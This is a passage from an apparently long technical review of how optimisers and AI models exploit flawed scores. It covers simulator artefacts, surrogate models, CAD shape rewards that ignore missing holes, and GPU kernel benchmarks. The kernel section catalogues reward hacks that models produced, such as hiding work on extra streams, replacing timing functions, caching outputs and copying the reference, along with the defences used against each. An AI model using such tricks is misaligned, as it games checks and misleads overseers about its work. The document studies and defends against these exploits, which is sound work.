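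Ma and Zhao express the same danger as a probability. If a scoring model badly overrates a fraction p of all candidates, the chance that the winner of a search through N candidates is one of them can be roughly N × p when that product is small, and approaches certainty as the product grows. A fault that affects one design in ten thousand would rarely show up in a spot check of random designs, but it could determine the winner in about 63% of searches through ten thousand candidates.

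Real searches are more vulnerable to simulator errors than this calculation suggests, because it assumes that candidates are independent. ERA and the test-time training method for chips described in the previous section both build new designs from earlier high scorers, so if one design happens to exploit a bug, later designs based on it can exploit the bug more fully. Rerunning the simulation doesn't help, because a deterministic simulator will produce the same error each time.

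### Old artefacts in structural optimisation

Structural engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. In topology optimisation, a program divides a region into small elements and determines which of them should contain material, usually to make the stiffest structure from a fixed amount. The simplest square elements overestimate the stiffness of a checkerboard of solid and empty squares. In the simulation, two solid squares that touch only at a corner can pass force through that point, but in metal the connection would have no width, and the part would fold or fall apart. An optimiser with no safeguard fills parts of the structure with checkerboards because they appear to provide high stiffness for the material used.

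Sigmund and Petersson (1998), in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, surveyed this fault together with mesh dependence, which they define as getting qualitatively different designs when the elements change size. A finer mesh permits thinner struts, and splitting one strut into several thinner ones can keep improving the calculated stiffness, so refining the mesh produces ever more intricate structures without converging on a final design.

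Linear elasticity predicts infinite stress at a sharp inner corner, like the one in an L-shaped bracket. A simulation gives a finite value that rises as the mesh elements get smaller, so a design can meet a stress limit on a coarse mesh and exceed it on a fine one. The optimisation algorithm can also make the design depend on the mesh. In *Another source of mesh dependence in topology optimization* (2021), a standard algorithm was used to minimise the material in an L-shaped bracket under a stress limit. It produced different shapes on a uniform mesh of 139,264 elements and an uneven one of 53,122.

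Specialists have standard remedies for these artefacts. One is a density filter, which averages each element with its neighbours so that single-element patterns can't form. Another limits the total length of the boundary between solid and void. Du, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Allen–Cahn Residual-Constrained Topology Optimization via an Augmented Lagrangian Method*, instead constrain how sharply material can change to empty space. Their designs first appeared 1.4–12.3% more flexible than conventional ones, mostly because the blurred edges contained half-dense material that no real part would have. When they converted every element to fully solid or fully empty, keeping the volume the same, their designs were at least as stiff as the conventional ones in 45 of 48 cases.

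The remedies took years to develop and address a few kinds of fault in a mature class of programs. Brenner and colleagues had no catalogue of known faults for their solar simulator, so they had to find them one search at a time.

### Surrogate models and staying near the data

Many engineering simulations take hours, so engineers often train a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of the simulator or of a physical experiment, and optimise against that. A surrogate adds its own errors to the simulator's. The surrogate's errors are largest where it has seen few examples, and designs better than any known one often lie there. According to *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), the central difficulty of optimising from a fixed dataset is that the data may cover the best region poorly and the search moves to where the model is unreliable. *Black-Box Optimization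 From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) points out that errors compound in a step-by-step search, because each step away from the data starts from a point that an earlier error helped to choose.

Testing the surrogate on random designs gives little protection against such errors. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can have an R² (the usual measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) arbitrarily close to 1 and still pick the worst candidate available. They recommend auditing the winners. An engineer repeatedly draws a fresh pool of candidates, lets the surrogate choose one, and runs the slow simulation or experiment on that choice alone. If 59 winners in a row are acceptable, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than one winner in twenty is bad. Getting the same assurance from random designs, with pools of 1,000, could take on the order of 20,000 tests.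 Across 432 surrogates, Ma and Zhao's audit score had rank correlations of 0.89–0.99 with how well each surrogate chose when the audit used many tests, while the correlation for R² was as low as 0.33. Their test problems came from machine learning, where they could compute every true answer in advance, so the figures may not carry over to wings or amplifiers, though the argument about selection should.

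Conservative methods try to prevent the error instead of catching it afterwards. Some train the surrogate to give low predictions for designs far from the known ones. Others leave the predictions unchanged and restrain the search. *Diversity-Driven Offline Multi-Objective Optimization via Nested Pareto Set Learning* (2026) takes up one such method, *ARCOO*, from 2023. *ARCOO* trains a second network to give each design an "energy" that indicates how far it lies from the data, and damps the search where that distance is large.

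In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) trained a surrogate on 150,000 simulations of glider wings and placed two simpler restraints on the search. The search excluded any wing whose average distance from its 20 nearest neighbours in the data exceeded a set threshold, and it scored each wing by the pessimistic end of a range of predictions. They had calibrated this range on separate simulations to contain the true values about 95% of the time. Of 16,384 candidate shapes, 2,998 met the requirements. They fixed their choice of 20 wings before running any new simulations, then simulated each at three speeds.

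All 60 simulations met the requirements, and 58 fell inside the predicted ranges. The average error on the chosen wings was 0.0228 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.0223 on ordinary test designs and 0.0595 on test designs deliberately unlike the training data. Selection therefore barely raised the error, as it should with a conservative method. However, the new simulations used the same fast aerodynamic program that had produced the training data, and that program leaves out the viscosity of air. The result shows that the surrogate agreed with the simulator on the chosen wings, but a wing that exploits errors in the simulator itself would also have passed.

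These methods also restrict what a search can discover, because a distance limit excludes good unfamiliar designs along with bad ones. *ROOT* (2025) notes that all such approaches are limited by the amount of data available. In a field with few existing designs, that may leave few new designs close enough to the surrogate's training data for the search to consider.

### Checking the winner in a different model

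A separate, more detailed simulation can reveal errors that the original simulation shares with its surrogate. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, had such a simulation for a magnesium stent, the small mesh tube that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesigned the stent to lower the strain in its bends. Each design was tested in a finite-element simulation that took about two hours, and GPT-6 Astra could use 15 of these simulations.

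Starostina and colleagues closed several loopholes in advance. They set every limit as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a longer stent shortens by a smaller percentage when it expands, without being any better. In trial calls, the model did lengthen the stent. They ignored score differences smaller than the change caused by rebuilding and re-meshing the same design. They also scored each design on a high percentile of the strains across its 60 bends rather than on the single highest strain, which depends heavily on the mesh and on the artificial supports that hold the stent still in the simulation.

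In one trial, the researchers removed all mention of stents and physics from the prompt and left only the numbers. GPT-6 Astra then exploited the supports by moving a connecting link away from one of the supported bends, which avoided an artefact of the set-up but did not improve the stent. When the prompt described the part, the model proposed a sensible change to the struts. Knowing what the numbers stood for seems to have kept it working on the real problem, though the evidence comes from only a few calls.

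Tosca, a commercial shape optimiser that uses no language model, went wrong in a more familiar way. Starting from the original stent, it reduced its target, the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, by 39%. But strain built up inside the regions it could not move, reaching about 2.7 times the highest value in the material data. The simulation holds stress constant beyond that value, so extra strain no longer affected the target. On the researchers' measure, the best design from this run was 10% better than the original. They add that an expert might have got better results from Tosca with a different set-up.

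One of GPT-6 Astra's earlier designs had 25% less strain than the original in the two-hour simulation. In an independent model that also covers crimping the stent onto its balloon and damage to the metal, the reduction was 14%, a little over half as large. Part of the difference comes from the change of model and alloy, so not all of it is selection error. The independent model also showed that the new stent needed about 16% more force to crimp and that neighbouring bends touched when it was fully crimped. The two-hour simulation could not have shown either side effect. The best design of the whole study, with 32% less strain, was not tested in the independent model.

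### Searching on real hardware

Another way to avoid simulator error is to test designs on physical hardware. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip and scored each attempt by measuring its output. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, using 100 logic cells and no clock. After about 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, and only 32 of the cells affected its performance. Several of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed their values. They probably acted on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, effects that a digital simulator leaves out.

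So the circuit exploited real physics, but physics specific to one area of one chip. When Thompson loaded the same circuit into a different area of that chip, its score fell by about 7%. It worked reliably only across the 10 °C temperature range in which it had evolved. Thompson did not try a second chip in this experiment, but he expected problems because manufacturing variation makes every chip slightly different. He proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, from separate batches and at different temperatures and voltages, and scoring each circuit on all of them.

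## What a shape-matching score leaves out in mechanical CAD

Most systems that learn to write CAD programs train without a physics simulator, so the model has no physics solver to exploit. The training software runs the model's program, checks that it builds a solid, and compares that solid with a target shape. Geometry software measures shapes fairly accurately, but the score measures only shape, so a part can match its target closely and still fail to do its job.

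### Two ways to compare shapes

One common reward is intersection over union, or IoU. For a generated solid A and a target solid B:

IoU(A, B) = volume(A ∩ B) / volume(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the volume the two solids share divided by the volume that at least one of them fills. Identical solids score 1 and solids that don't overlap score 0. Joglekar and colleagues used IoU as their whole reward. *CME-CAD* (2025) combines it with rewards for correct formatting and for code that runs, and also measures how far the part's origin is from the target's.

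Chamfer distance compares surfaces instead. Software scatters points over both surfaces, giving a set X for the generated part and Y for the target, and finds each point's nearest neighbour in the other set:

CD(X, Y) = (1/|X|) Σₓ min_y ‖x − y‖² + (1/|Y|) Σ_y minₓ ‖x − y‖²

A smaller distance is better, so training has to convert it into a reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-Fidelity CAD Generation via LLM-Driven Program Generation*, use

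reward = 1 − min(CD, 0.2) / 0.2

which falls from 1 to 0 as the distance grows to 0.2. A program that doesn't run earns 0.

### A plate without its bolt holes

Suppose a plate measures 100 × 100 × 10 mm and has four 5 mm bolt holes drilled through it. Each hole removes π × 2.5² × 10 ≈ 196 mm³, so the four remove about 785 mm³ from the original 100,000 mm³. If a model leaves the holes out, its solid and the correct one share about 99,215 mm³ and together fill 100,000 mm³. The IoU is about 0.992, even though the plate can't be bolted down without the holes.

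Chamfer distance penalizes the error even less. If the plate is scaled so that its long sides measure 1, and the points are dense, the missing holes produce a distance of about 0.00002, which the formula above converts to a reward of 0.9999.

Because IoU puts every error into one number, it can also rank parts in an order no engineer would choose:

| Plate the model produces | IoU | Can it be bolted down as intended? |
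|---|---|---|
| Correct outline, no holes | 0.992 | No |
| Four correct holes, plate 0.1 mm too thick | 0.990 | In most uses, yes |
| Four holes, each 6 mm out of place | 0.984 | No |

A misplaced hole lowers the score twice, once for the material left where the hole should be and once for the material removed from the wrong place. For this plate, a hole more than about 2 mm out of place lowers the score more than a missing hole does, so a model that is unsure where the holes go scores better by leaving them out. GRPO, the training method described earlier, magnifies small differences in reward, so if a group of attempts differed only in their holes, training would still favour the attempts with correct holes. But attempts usually differ in other ways too, and a 1% error in thickness is enough to outweigh all four holes.

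Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DrawScore*, derive a general rule for how quickly such errors fade from a score. An error of size s on a part of size L has a weight proportional to

(s / L)^(k + q)

Here k is the number of dimensions the score averages over: 3 for a solid, 2 for a surface and 1 for lines. The exponent q describes how the penalty grows with distance, and is 0 if the penalty is fixed. IoU has k = 3 and q = 0, so halving both the diameter and the depth of a blind hole cuts its weight in the score to an eighth. For Chamfer distance, k + q is also 3 with plain distances, which Chen and colleagues use, and 4 with the squared distances above. When they removed blind holes of six sizes from a test part, the measured exponents came within 0.2 of the predictions.

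Chen and colleagues' alternative score compares engineering drawings. It projects both parts into front, top and right views, including hidden lines, and uses the score of the worst-matching view. A small hole still leaves complete lines in a drawing, so its weight in the score shrinks only in proportion to its size. They applied both scores to 1,188 parts made by existing CAD agents. Of the 1,007 parts with an IoU of at least 0.95, 18.9% scored below 0.95 on the drawings. Only 1.2% of the parts that scored well on the drawings had an IoU below 0.95.

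These small features matter more as models improve. *CADENA* (2026) reports average IoUs of 0.88 to 0.96 on three test sets for a model trained on IoU, which leaves little room for the score to separate good parts from nearly good ones. One response is to tighten the tolerance. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) gives full credit for volume only if the error is at most 0.1%, and none if it reaches 1%. The plate without holes has an error of 0.79%, close to the 1% cutoff. If the four holes were 1.7 mm wide, leaving them out would change the volume by only 0.09%, and the plate would still get full credit for volume, although the benchmark also compares surfaces.

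### What different rewards teach

A reward that depends only on whether the CAD program executes gives every valid solid the same score. Simple shapes need fewer operations, so less can go wrong, and training may favour them. *ConCAD* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a reward can drive a model towards trivial solids such as a cube, but reports no experiment that shows this.

In a closely related experiment, Chen and colleagues gave a model a reward of 1 for any valid solid and 0 otherwise. The share of valid outputs rose from 75.2% to 86.9%, but the surface F-score, which measures how much of the generated and target surfaces coincide within a small tolerance, fell from 0.307 to 0.191. The model had learned to make cruder parts that were valid more often. Average IoU rose from 0.338 to 0.358, so anyone tracking only IoU would have seen an improvement.

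*ConCAD*, which turns a picture of a part into a CAD program, adds a reward at the level of the code:

R = 0.1 × R_exec + 0.3 × R_con + 1.0 × R_IoU

R_exec is 1 if the program produces a solid and 0 if it doesn't. R_con is the share of the reference code's relations that the generated code reproduces. It counts eight kinds of relation, covering such things as positions, proportions and mirrored or repeated features. Text matching finds them without running either program, so a program that crashes can still earn partial credit for having the right structure. R_con can also distinguish two parts that have similar volumes but follow different design logic. R_IoU measures the overlap of the finished solids.

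On one standard test set, this reward raised IoU from 0.717 after imitation training to 0.734. Zhai and colleagues also measured the share of geometric relations, such as shared axes and parallel faces, that were preserved in the finished solid, and it rose from 0.903 to 0.913. These gains are small, and they give no error ranges for them. On a harder set, IoU rose from 0.443 to 0.507 and the share of preserved relations from 0.768 to 0.781. Without the code-level term, IoU on the first set fell to 0.700, below the imitation-trained model. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to sparse feedback, but Joglekar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both improved IoU by training on IoU alone, so the fall may have more to do with this particular training run.

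The overlap term can also miss errors in overall size and small holes. A single picture doesn't show a part's size, so the software rescales both solids before comparing them. A plate built at half size would earn the full overlap reward, even though the bolts wouldn't fit. The software also estimates the overlap from 8,192 random points. On the example plate, an average of about one point would land inside a 2 mm hole drilled 4 mm deep, and in roughly a third of evaluations none would.

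Niu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intent to Execution*, try to reward meaning as well as shape. Their system, CAD-RL, uses

R = R_exec × (λ_geom × IoU + λ_eval × R_eval)

where the two λ values are weights. Because R_exec multiplies everything else, a program that doesn't run earns nothing, whereas in *ConCAD* it can earn up to 0.3. R_eval comes from GPT-4o, which scores how well the code matches the request. Its instructions call for heavy deductions if the code builds a feature in the wrong reference frame or assigns a dimension to the wrong parameter.

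GPT-4o might detect missing bolt holes if the request mentions them, but it doesn't test whether a bolt fits or a bracket holds under load. Its score for function is a language model's judgment based on the code. Using that score also reintroduces a learned judge that training can exploit, as in chatbot training. Reinforcement learning with the combined reward raised IoU from 63.9% to 72.3% for everyday descriptions and from 64.5% to 78.7% for expert specifications. Niu and colleagues did not train a version without GPT-4o's score, so the score's contribution to these gains is unknown.

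A more sensitive geometric reward made only a modest difference in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Training on their drawing score raised that score from 0.242 to 0.272, while training on IoU raised it to 0.263 and produced a higher IoU. Both runs used the same data, with 153 parts held out for testing. The model was still making large errors, which training on IoU corrects well enough. A drawing score should have a greater advantage over IoU for a model whose parts are already nearly right, but this experiment did not test such a model.

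Li and colleagues' results hint that shape rewards can discourage small features. Their Chamfer reward cut invalid outputs from 42.67% to 1.01% on parts with rounded edges, bevelled edges or hollowed-out interiors, but the score for choosing those finishing commands correctly fell from 91.44 to 85.35. Rounding an edge barely changes the Chamfer distance and adds an operation that can fail, so the reward provides little incentive to keep it. If the command score covers only programs that run, it could also have fallen because programs for harder parts stopped crashing and entered the average.

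Another approach is to teach small features through examples. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *IterCAD* that a slight error in a hole's diameter can make a CAD program unusable. They deliberately damaged correct programs, for instance by deleting holes or changing their number or size, and trained a model to repair them. After reinforcement learning, the full system reached an IoU of 91.61%, compared with 64.26% without the repair examples. IoU can't show how much of that gain came from getting the holes right.

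### The target is already a design

Joglekar and colleagues use IoU because many datasets contain finished shapes but no standardised code to imitate. However, people had still designed their target parts. Li and colleagues likewise took their targets from about 140,000 real-world CAD models, and *ConCAD* needs the reference program as well as the shape. These methods replace word-by-word imitation of code, but the model still learns to reproduce existing designs.

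Software can generate targets too, but then the model learns to match the software's designs, whether or not they would work.

The drawing score works without a three-dimensional target, but it still requires an engineering drawing, which is a finished design in another format. Chen and colleagues had a model produce eight candidates for each of 20 parts and picked the one that best matched the input drawing, which raised the average drawing score from 0.546 to 0.591.

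An engineer who needs a new bracket to carry a given load has no target shape or drawing to calculate an IoU against. Even when a target exists, it is one solution among many. A bracket with a different but equally strong shape would score badly, and training would push the model back towards the target.

### Scoring what the part does

Some recent benchmarks measure whether a part would work. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) gave eight general-purpose models 300 parts each to build from descriptions and pictures. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced valid solids and would have passed an execution check. Only 432 of these also met the engineering requirements, which included dimensions, hole counts and basic manufacturing rules such as a minimum wall thickness of 1 mm.

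Singh and colleagues then put the generated and reference parts under the same loads in a finite-element simulation. The results agreed in 27% to 46% of the cases that could be compared, depending on the model. The solver failed in only 5 of 1,809 attempts, but in 554 others it finished and the part violated an engineering limit or behaved differently from the reference. Models that got more parts to the simulation stage were no more likely to get the physics right.

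The benchmark also varied the parts' dimensions. In one program, the parameter for a flange's radius wrongly controlled the circle of bolt holes too. At the smallest radius, the part's stress was 3.43 MPa, compared with 1.15 MPa in the reference. A single comparison at the default size could miss this error. But the structural test depends on a reference part, and the benchmark assigned the loads because the original files didn't record them. The AI models tested were also older than the best available in late 2026.

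Fit between parts is harder still. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 106 designs, many of them assemblies such as chairs. For a tongue that slides into a slot, its software subtracts the tongue's width from the slot's to find the clearance. The software also checks that the right components exist and connect correctly, and a vision-language model judges the drawings for function and stability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that ran for 99.06% of the designs, but only 57.55% passed every check. In the joints that the software could measure, the model's clearances were off by 0.33 mm on average, which can matter in a close-fitting joint.

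Most of the models tested on this benchmark also produced designs with fewer holes than the reference designs. A shape-matching reward may not have caused this, since these were general-purpose models, but such a reward would do little to correct it. Professional designers built the first CAD models in *MUSE*, a language model created variants, and experts reviewed the specifications. Nobody manufactured or assembled the reference designs.

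Son, Park and colleagues (2026) use no target shape in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*. They wrote 50 engineering briefs based on patents, standards, catalogues and student competitions, each with numerical requirements, and any shape that meets those requirements passes. One brief, for the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle, specifies the tube diameter, limits the stress to 246.7 MPa and the movement near the driver's helmet to 25 mm, and requires a 50% margin against buckling in a rollover.

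Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, none of the 400 first attempts met every requirement. After one round of feedback from the finite-element analysis, one of another 400 attempts met every requirement. In a longer run, GPT-5.5 received increasingly detailed feedback over up to ten attempts. It fully met 9 of the 50 briefs, and the average share of requirements met rose from 38.8% to 60.5%.

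Some of the nine passes reflected real engineering. In one, a steel column that had been too slender became a braced box of four members and stayed under its mass limit. In three others, the design already had mostly the right physics and passed once the agent supplied missing mass figures or labels that the checking software needed. The agents also label the surfaces where loads and supports apply, so they control part of their own test. The same checks guided the revisions and decided the final result, so the nine passes need confirmation from a test the agents haven't seen.

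These three studies show that current models often fail functional checks, and that feedback can help an agent revise a particular design. None of the studies trained a model on its checks, so we don't know from them whether training on load, fit and clearance would make models better at design or only better at satisfying the checker.

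## How often models cheat the measurement in GPU kernel training

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, usually to do one step of a neural network, such as multiplying two matrices. Writing a fast kernel takes detailed knowledge of the hardware, and few people do it well. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) notes that most optimised kernels are proprietary. One public training set has 18,162 kernel examples, compared with 96 million Python samples in a standard collection of code.

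Scoring a kernel is easy to automate. Software runs the new kernel and a reference version on the same inputs, checks that the outputs agree within a tolerance, and times both. Several groups have trained or tested models on such scores and counted how often the models exploited them. The solar panel, stent and CAD projects described earlier published no such counts.

Much of this work uses KernelBench, a set of 250 problems that each come with a reference program in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, score a correct kernel as

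score = 0.3 + T_reference / T_kernel

where T is the running time. An incorrect kernel scores 0. A kernel twice as fast as the reference earns 2.3, and one that only appears to be 18 times as fast would earn 18.3, so an error in the timing can be worth far more than honest work.

### Hiding work from the clock

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its GPUs. In their first version, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) exploited a gap in KernelBench's timing method, which produced an apparent 18-fold overall speedup.

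A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. KernelBench timed each kernel by putting one time stamp before it and another after it on the main stream. The generated programs opened extra streams and ran the computation there. This left the main stream with little to do, so the GPU recorded the second time stamp almost immediately, while the computation was still running. The computation finished before the benchmark compared the outputs, and the answers were right. The fix makes the main stream wait for all the others before the GPU records the second time stamp. Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent cheating. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) also gives its agents such instructions but does not count them as enforcement.

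Li and colleagues credit GitHub users with finding a different timing exploit. The program returned an object that looked like a finished result, but the arithmetic ran only when the correctness test read the object, after the timer had stopped.

The final CUDA-L1 system had an average speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. Some very large speedups were real. One task multiplied a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by a full matrix. The model's kernel ran 64 times as fast as the reference because it skipped the multiplications by zero. A rule that rejected every implausible speedup would have rejected this one too.

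### Nvidia's count

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) ran AI agents on 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, found in 259 submissions (6.4%), was to compute in lower precision than the problem required and convert the result back. Another 134 (3.3%) replaced functions the benchmark used for timing, and 100 (2.5%) hid work on extra streams. A further 67 (1.6%) stored the right output during the correctness test and returned it during the timed runs.

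Lin and colleagues at Nvidia combine several defences. While a kernel runs, their software counts threads, forces hidden GPU work to finish, and checks that the timing functions are still at their original memory addresses. Each timed run gets fresh copies of the inputs at new addresses, so a program can't use an address to look up a stored answer. A language model also reads the source code of every submission for tricks that are hard to catch at run time. People review any kernel that might become a new baseline.

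The benchmark also calculates the shortest running time that the hardware should allow:

T_limit = max(operations / peak computing rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

If a kernel beats this limit, either the measurement or the limit is wrong, so Lin and colleagues investigate. This check works even on an exploit nobody has seen before, provided the exploit makes the kernel appear faster than the limit allows. One drawback of the defences is that the benchmark bans extra streams altogether, even for programs that would use them legitimately.

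The 14.5% leaves out any exploit that got past the checks and may include legitimate kernels that the reviewing model wrongly flagged. It also isn't comparable with the 32.8% from CUDA-L1, where training had rewarded the exploit and the count covered one program per problem, so the two figures don't show that cheating halved between 2025 and 2026.

### Copying the reference and doing the easy part

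Baronio and colleagues first tried a seven-billion-parameter model, which often copied the PyTorch reference or wrote a broken kernel along with code that ran PyTorch if the kernel failed. A copy is correct and runs at the reference's speed, so it scores 1.3. The model could rarely write a working kernel, so the copies were probably the only attempts that earned any reward, and training reinforced them strongly for the reason given earlier.

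Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable model with 32 billion parameters, which found a subtler shortcut. On problems that chain several operations together, it wrote kernels for the simple operations and left the convolution, the step most worth optimising, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero to any answer that used PyTorch's own operators. Under the stricter rules, training raised the share of unseen tasks solved from 56% to 82%, and the mean speed from 0.53 to 1.10 times the reference, taking the best of 16 attempts at each task.

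Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, call this second habit "lazy optimization" and separate it from reward hacking, because the kernel works and the small gain may be real. They tested an earlier model, AutoTriton, on problems that chain operations. Its code was at least as fast as the reference on 30.6% of them, but at least 20% faster on only 9.2%. On the simplest problems, about 10% of its answers were reward hacks. AutoTriton's training gave zero reward to code without the label that marks a kernel, and the model learned to write labelled kernels that the program never called.

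When Tehrani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5 to write kernels, they identified six types of hack:

- calling the reference operation directly
- passing the reference's result through a kernel that only copies it
- running kernels that add zero or multiply by one
- running a real kernel and ignoring its output
- placing the kernel in a branch that never runs
- defining a kernel and never calling it

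The paper gives no count for each type. The first defence traces the code from its starting point and rejects it if no kernel is reachable. That stops the last type, but a kernel that merely copies its input is reachable and passes. GPT-5 therefore reviews the remaining code against a list of known hacks and can report new kinds. Fine-tuning raised the share of problems solved correctly on the first attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%.

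### Clock, correctness test or task definition

The exploits differ in which part of the measurement failed, and so in what would repair it.

| What failed | Exploits | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The clock | Work on extra streams, replaced timing functions, results computed after timing, stored outputs | Wait for all work, protect the timer, check that the output exists, change the inputs |
| The correctness test | Leftover answers in memory, shortcuts that suit only the test inputs, errors smaller than the tolerance | Isolate the reference's output, vary the inputs, tighten the tolerance |
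| The definition of the task | Copying the reference, kernels that do nothing useful, optimising only the easy parts | State which work the new kernel must do, and check that it does it |

A bug in KernelBench let new kernels reuse the reference implementation's answers. The reference ran first, and the new kernel could then receive the same memory for its output. If the new kernel filled in only half the values, the other half were already correct from the reference run. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the new kernel first.

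*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a shortcut that passed the benchmark's test only because none of the inputs was negative. The task was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and KernelBench drew its inputs from between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the dimensions used in the test, and the benchmark reported a 374-fold speedup. The kernel computed ReLU properly for other dimensions, so testing more sizes would not have exposed the shortcut, but reversing the sign of the inputs did.

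Varying the size does catch other faults. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) varied the test conditions for 24 kernels and compared the outputs with a high-precision reference. These tests caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 sound ones. But researchers disagree about whether a kernel has to work at every size. Zhang and colleagues accept kernels built for one size as normal engineering, whereas *Kernel Contracts* (2026) treats failure at untested sizes as a breach of an implicit contract.

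A loose tolerance can make a correctness test meaningless. Softmax, for example, converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With 10,000 random inputs between 0 and 1, every share is below 0.0002. Zhang and colleagues and Tehrani and colleagues both use a tolerance of 0.001, so a kernel that outputs only zeros falls within that tolerance everywhere. SOL-ExecBench rejects all-zero outputs partly for this reason, but a kernel could output a tiny nonzero number instead. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) compared tolerances in use with the errors that correct kernels make. For one attention kernel, the tolerance was about 2,184 times looser than the calibrated value.

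Repairs to the task definition can also reject valid solutions. *iCoder-27B* found its model passing off PyTorch's work as its own and banned the practice on every task. The ban then rejected valid, faster solutions on KernelBench, where the paper's rules allowed a program to replace only some of the operations and leave the rest to PyTorch. The ban now applies only to tasks that forbid such delegation, so whether a program counts as a hack can depend on the task.

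### Whether lower precision is cheating

Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers makes them faster to move and multiply, but reduces their precision from about seven significant digits to about three. Lin and colleagues list this switch as an exploit, but allow it if the inputs and outputs keep their formats and the errors stay within tight limits. PyTorch itself has a setting, TF32, that speeds up matrix multiplication by using fewer digits.

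Zhang and colleagues regard TF32 as normal practice and turned it on in the reference. With that change and a wider set of test inputs, GPT-5.5's average speed fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times that of the reference. The precision setting alone affected 21.2% of problems, and the new inputs alone affected 11.6%. Much of the apparent speedup came from comparing new kernels with a needlessly slow reference, a benchmark flaw that would exist even without cheating.

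Skalse and colleagues count behavior as reward hacking only if it harms the true objective. Whether lower precision does harm depends on the user. Many neural networks run well in 16 bits, and an engineer asked for a fast kernel might reasonably choose that precision. Using it without disclosing it breaks a rule if the instructions require 32-bit arithmetic, but if they don't specify a precision and the test accepts the result, the specification is at fault. Converting the answer back to 32 bits doesn't prove an attempt to hide the lower precision, because the next program may need that format. Excluding the precision cases lowers Nvidia's rate from 14.5% to about 8.1%, assuming each submission counts once. The remaining cases include the replaced timing functions, which are hard to explain innocently.

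*MKEvolve* (2026) reports that for chains of operations in a common 16-bit format, every fixed tolerance for numerical error either rejected correct kernels or missed faulty ones. In *RealisticTritonBench*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 31 tasks from changes that developers had accepted into PyTorch and other AI frameworks, then tested kernels written by five models inside those frameworks. On average, 43.2% of the attempts passed all the unit tests, but only 18.7% also preserved the full system's accuracy and speed.

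In one of the failures, the kernel added partial sums in an unpredictable order and rounded them differently from the original. Each error was tiny, and the kernel passed every unit test. But the errors built up across dozens of layers and thousands of steps of text generation, until the language model did worse on a set of maths problems. How much error was acceptable depended on the model using the kernel, so nobody could have worked it out from the kernel alone.

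Testing the whole system also makes the known exploits harder to use. A separate program measures the time from request to response, which includes work on any GPU stream. If a kernel returns stored answers, later calculations soon go wrong. Huang and colleagues support this claim only by argument, and the models they tested had not been trained to improve the full-system score.

A full-system speed test would provide a weak training reward. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) estimates that in transformers, the networks behind language models, generated kernels could address only 8.9–16.8% of the workload. If that is a share of running time, cutting the time for that part by 10% would save only 0.9–1.7% overall, which is close to the variation of about 1% between runs in Huang and colleagues' timings. Full-system tests therefore seem better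 suited to a final check than to scoring thousands of attempts.

### How far the analogy with circuits goes

The correctness exploits have close counterparts in circuit design. A testbench that never sends negative numbers would pass a circuit that can't handle them, just as KernelBench passed the false ReLU. Gaps in the task definition are likely to be worse for circuits, because every KernelBench problem includes a working reference program, while a circuit's specification may be a few paragraphs of text.

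Most of the timing exploits carry over less easily to circuit design. A generated kernel can run in the same process as the benchmark's timer and interfere with it. A circuit can't alter the software that calculates its speed from its gates and wires. However, an agent that also writes the timing tool's instructions could still distort the result, for example by telling the tool to ignore a slow path.

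The larger difference is that engineers can check a kernel more easily than a new chip. A kernel often finishes within milliseconds on the hardware it was written for, while a new chip can't run until a factory has made it. Li and colleagues ran each candidate kernel for 30 minutes, long enough for at least tens of thousands of comparisons, and repeated suspiciously fast results on a second GPU. Kernel researchers could remeasure whenever they liked, but outsiders still had to point out one of the exploits. Chip designers would have fewer chances to notice a false score before paying for manufacture.

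One advantage of digital circuits is that their outputs are exact bits, so the correctness test needs no tolerance. For some circuits, a proof tool can also verify the design for every possible input.

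## What tests and formal proofs establish about a digital circuit

Suppose a circuit gives a wrong output for a fraction p of its possible inputs. If a testbench draws n inputs at random and checks every output, the faulty circuit passes with probability

(1 − p)^n

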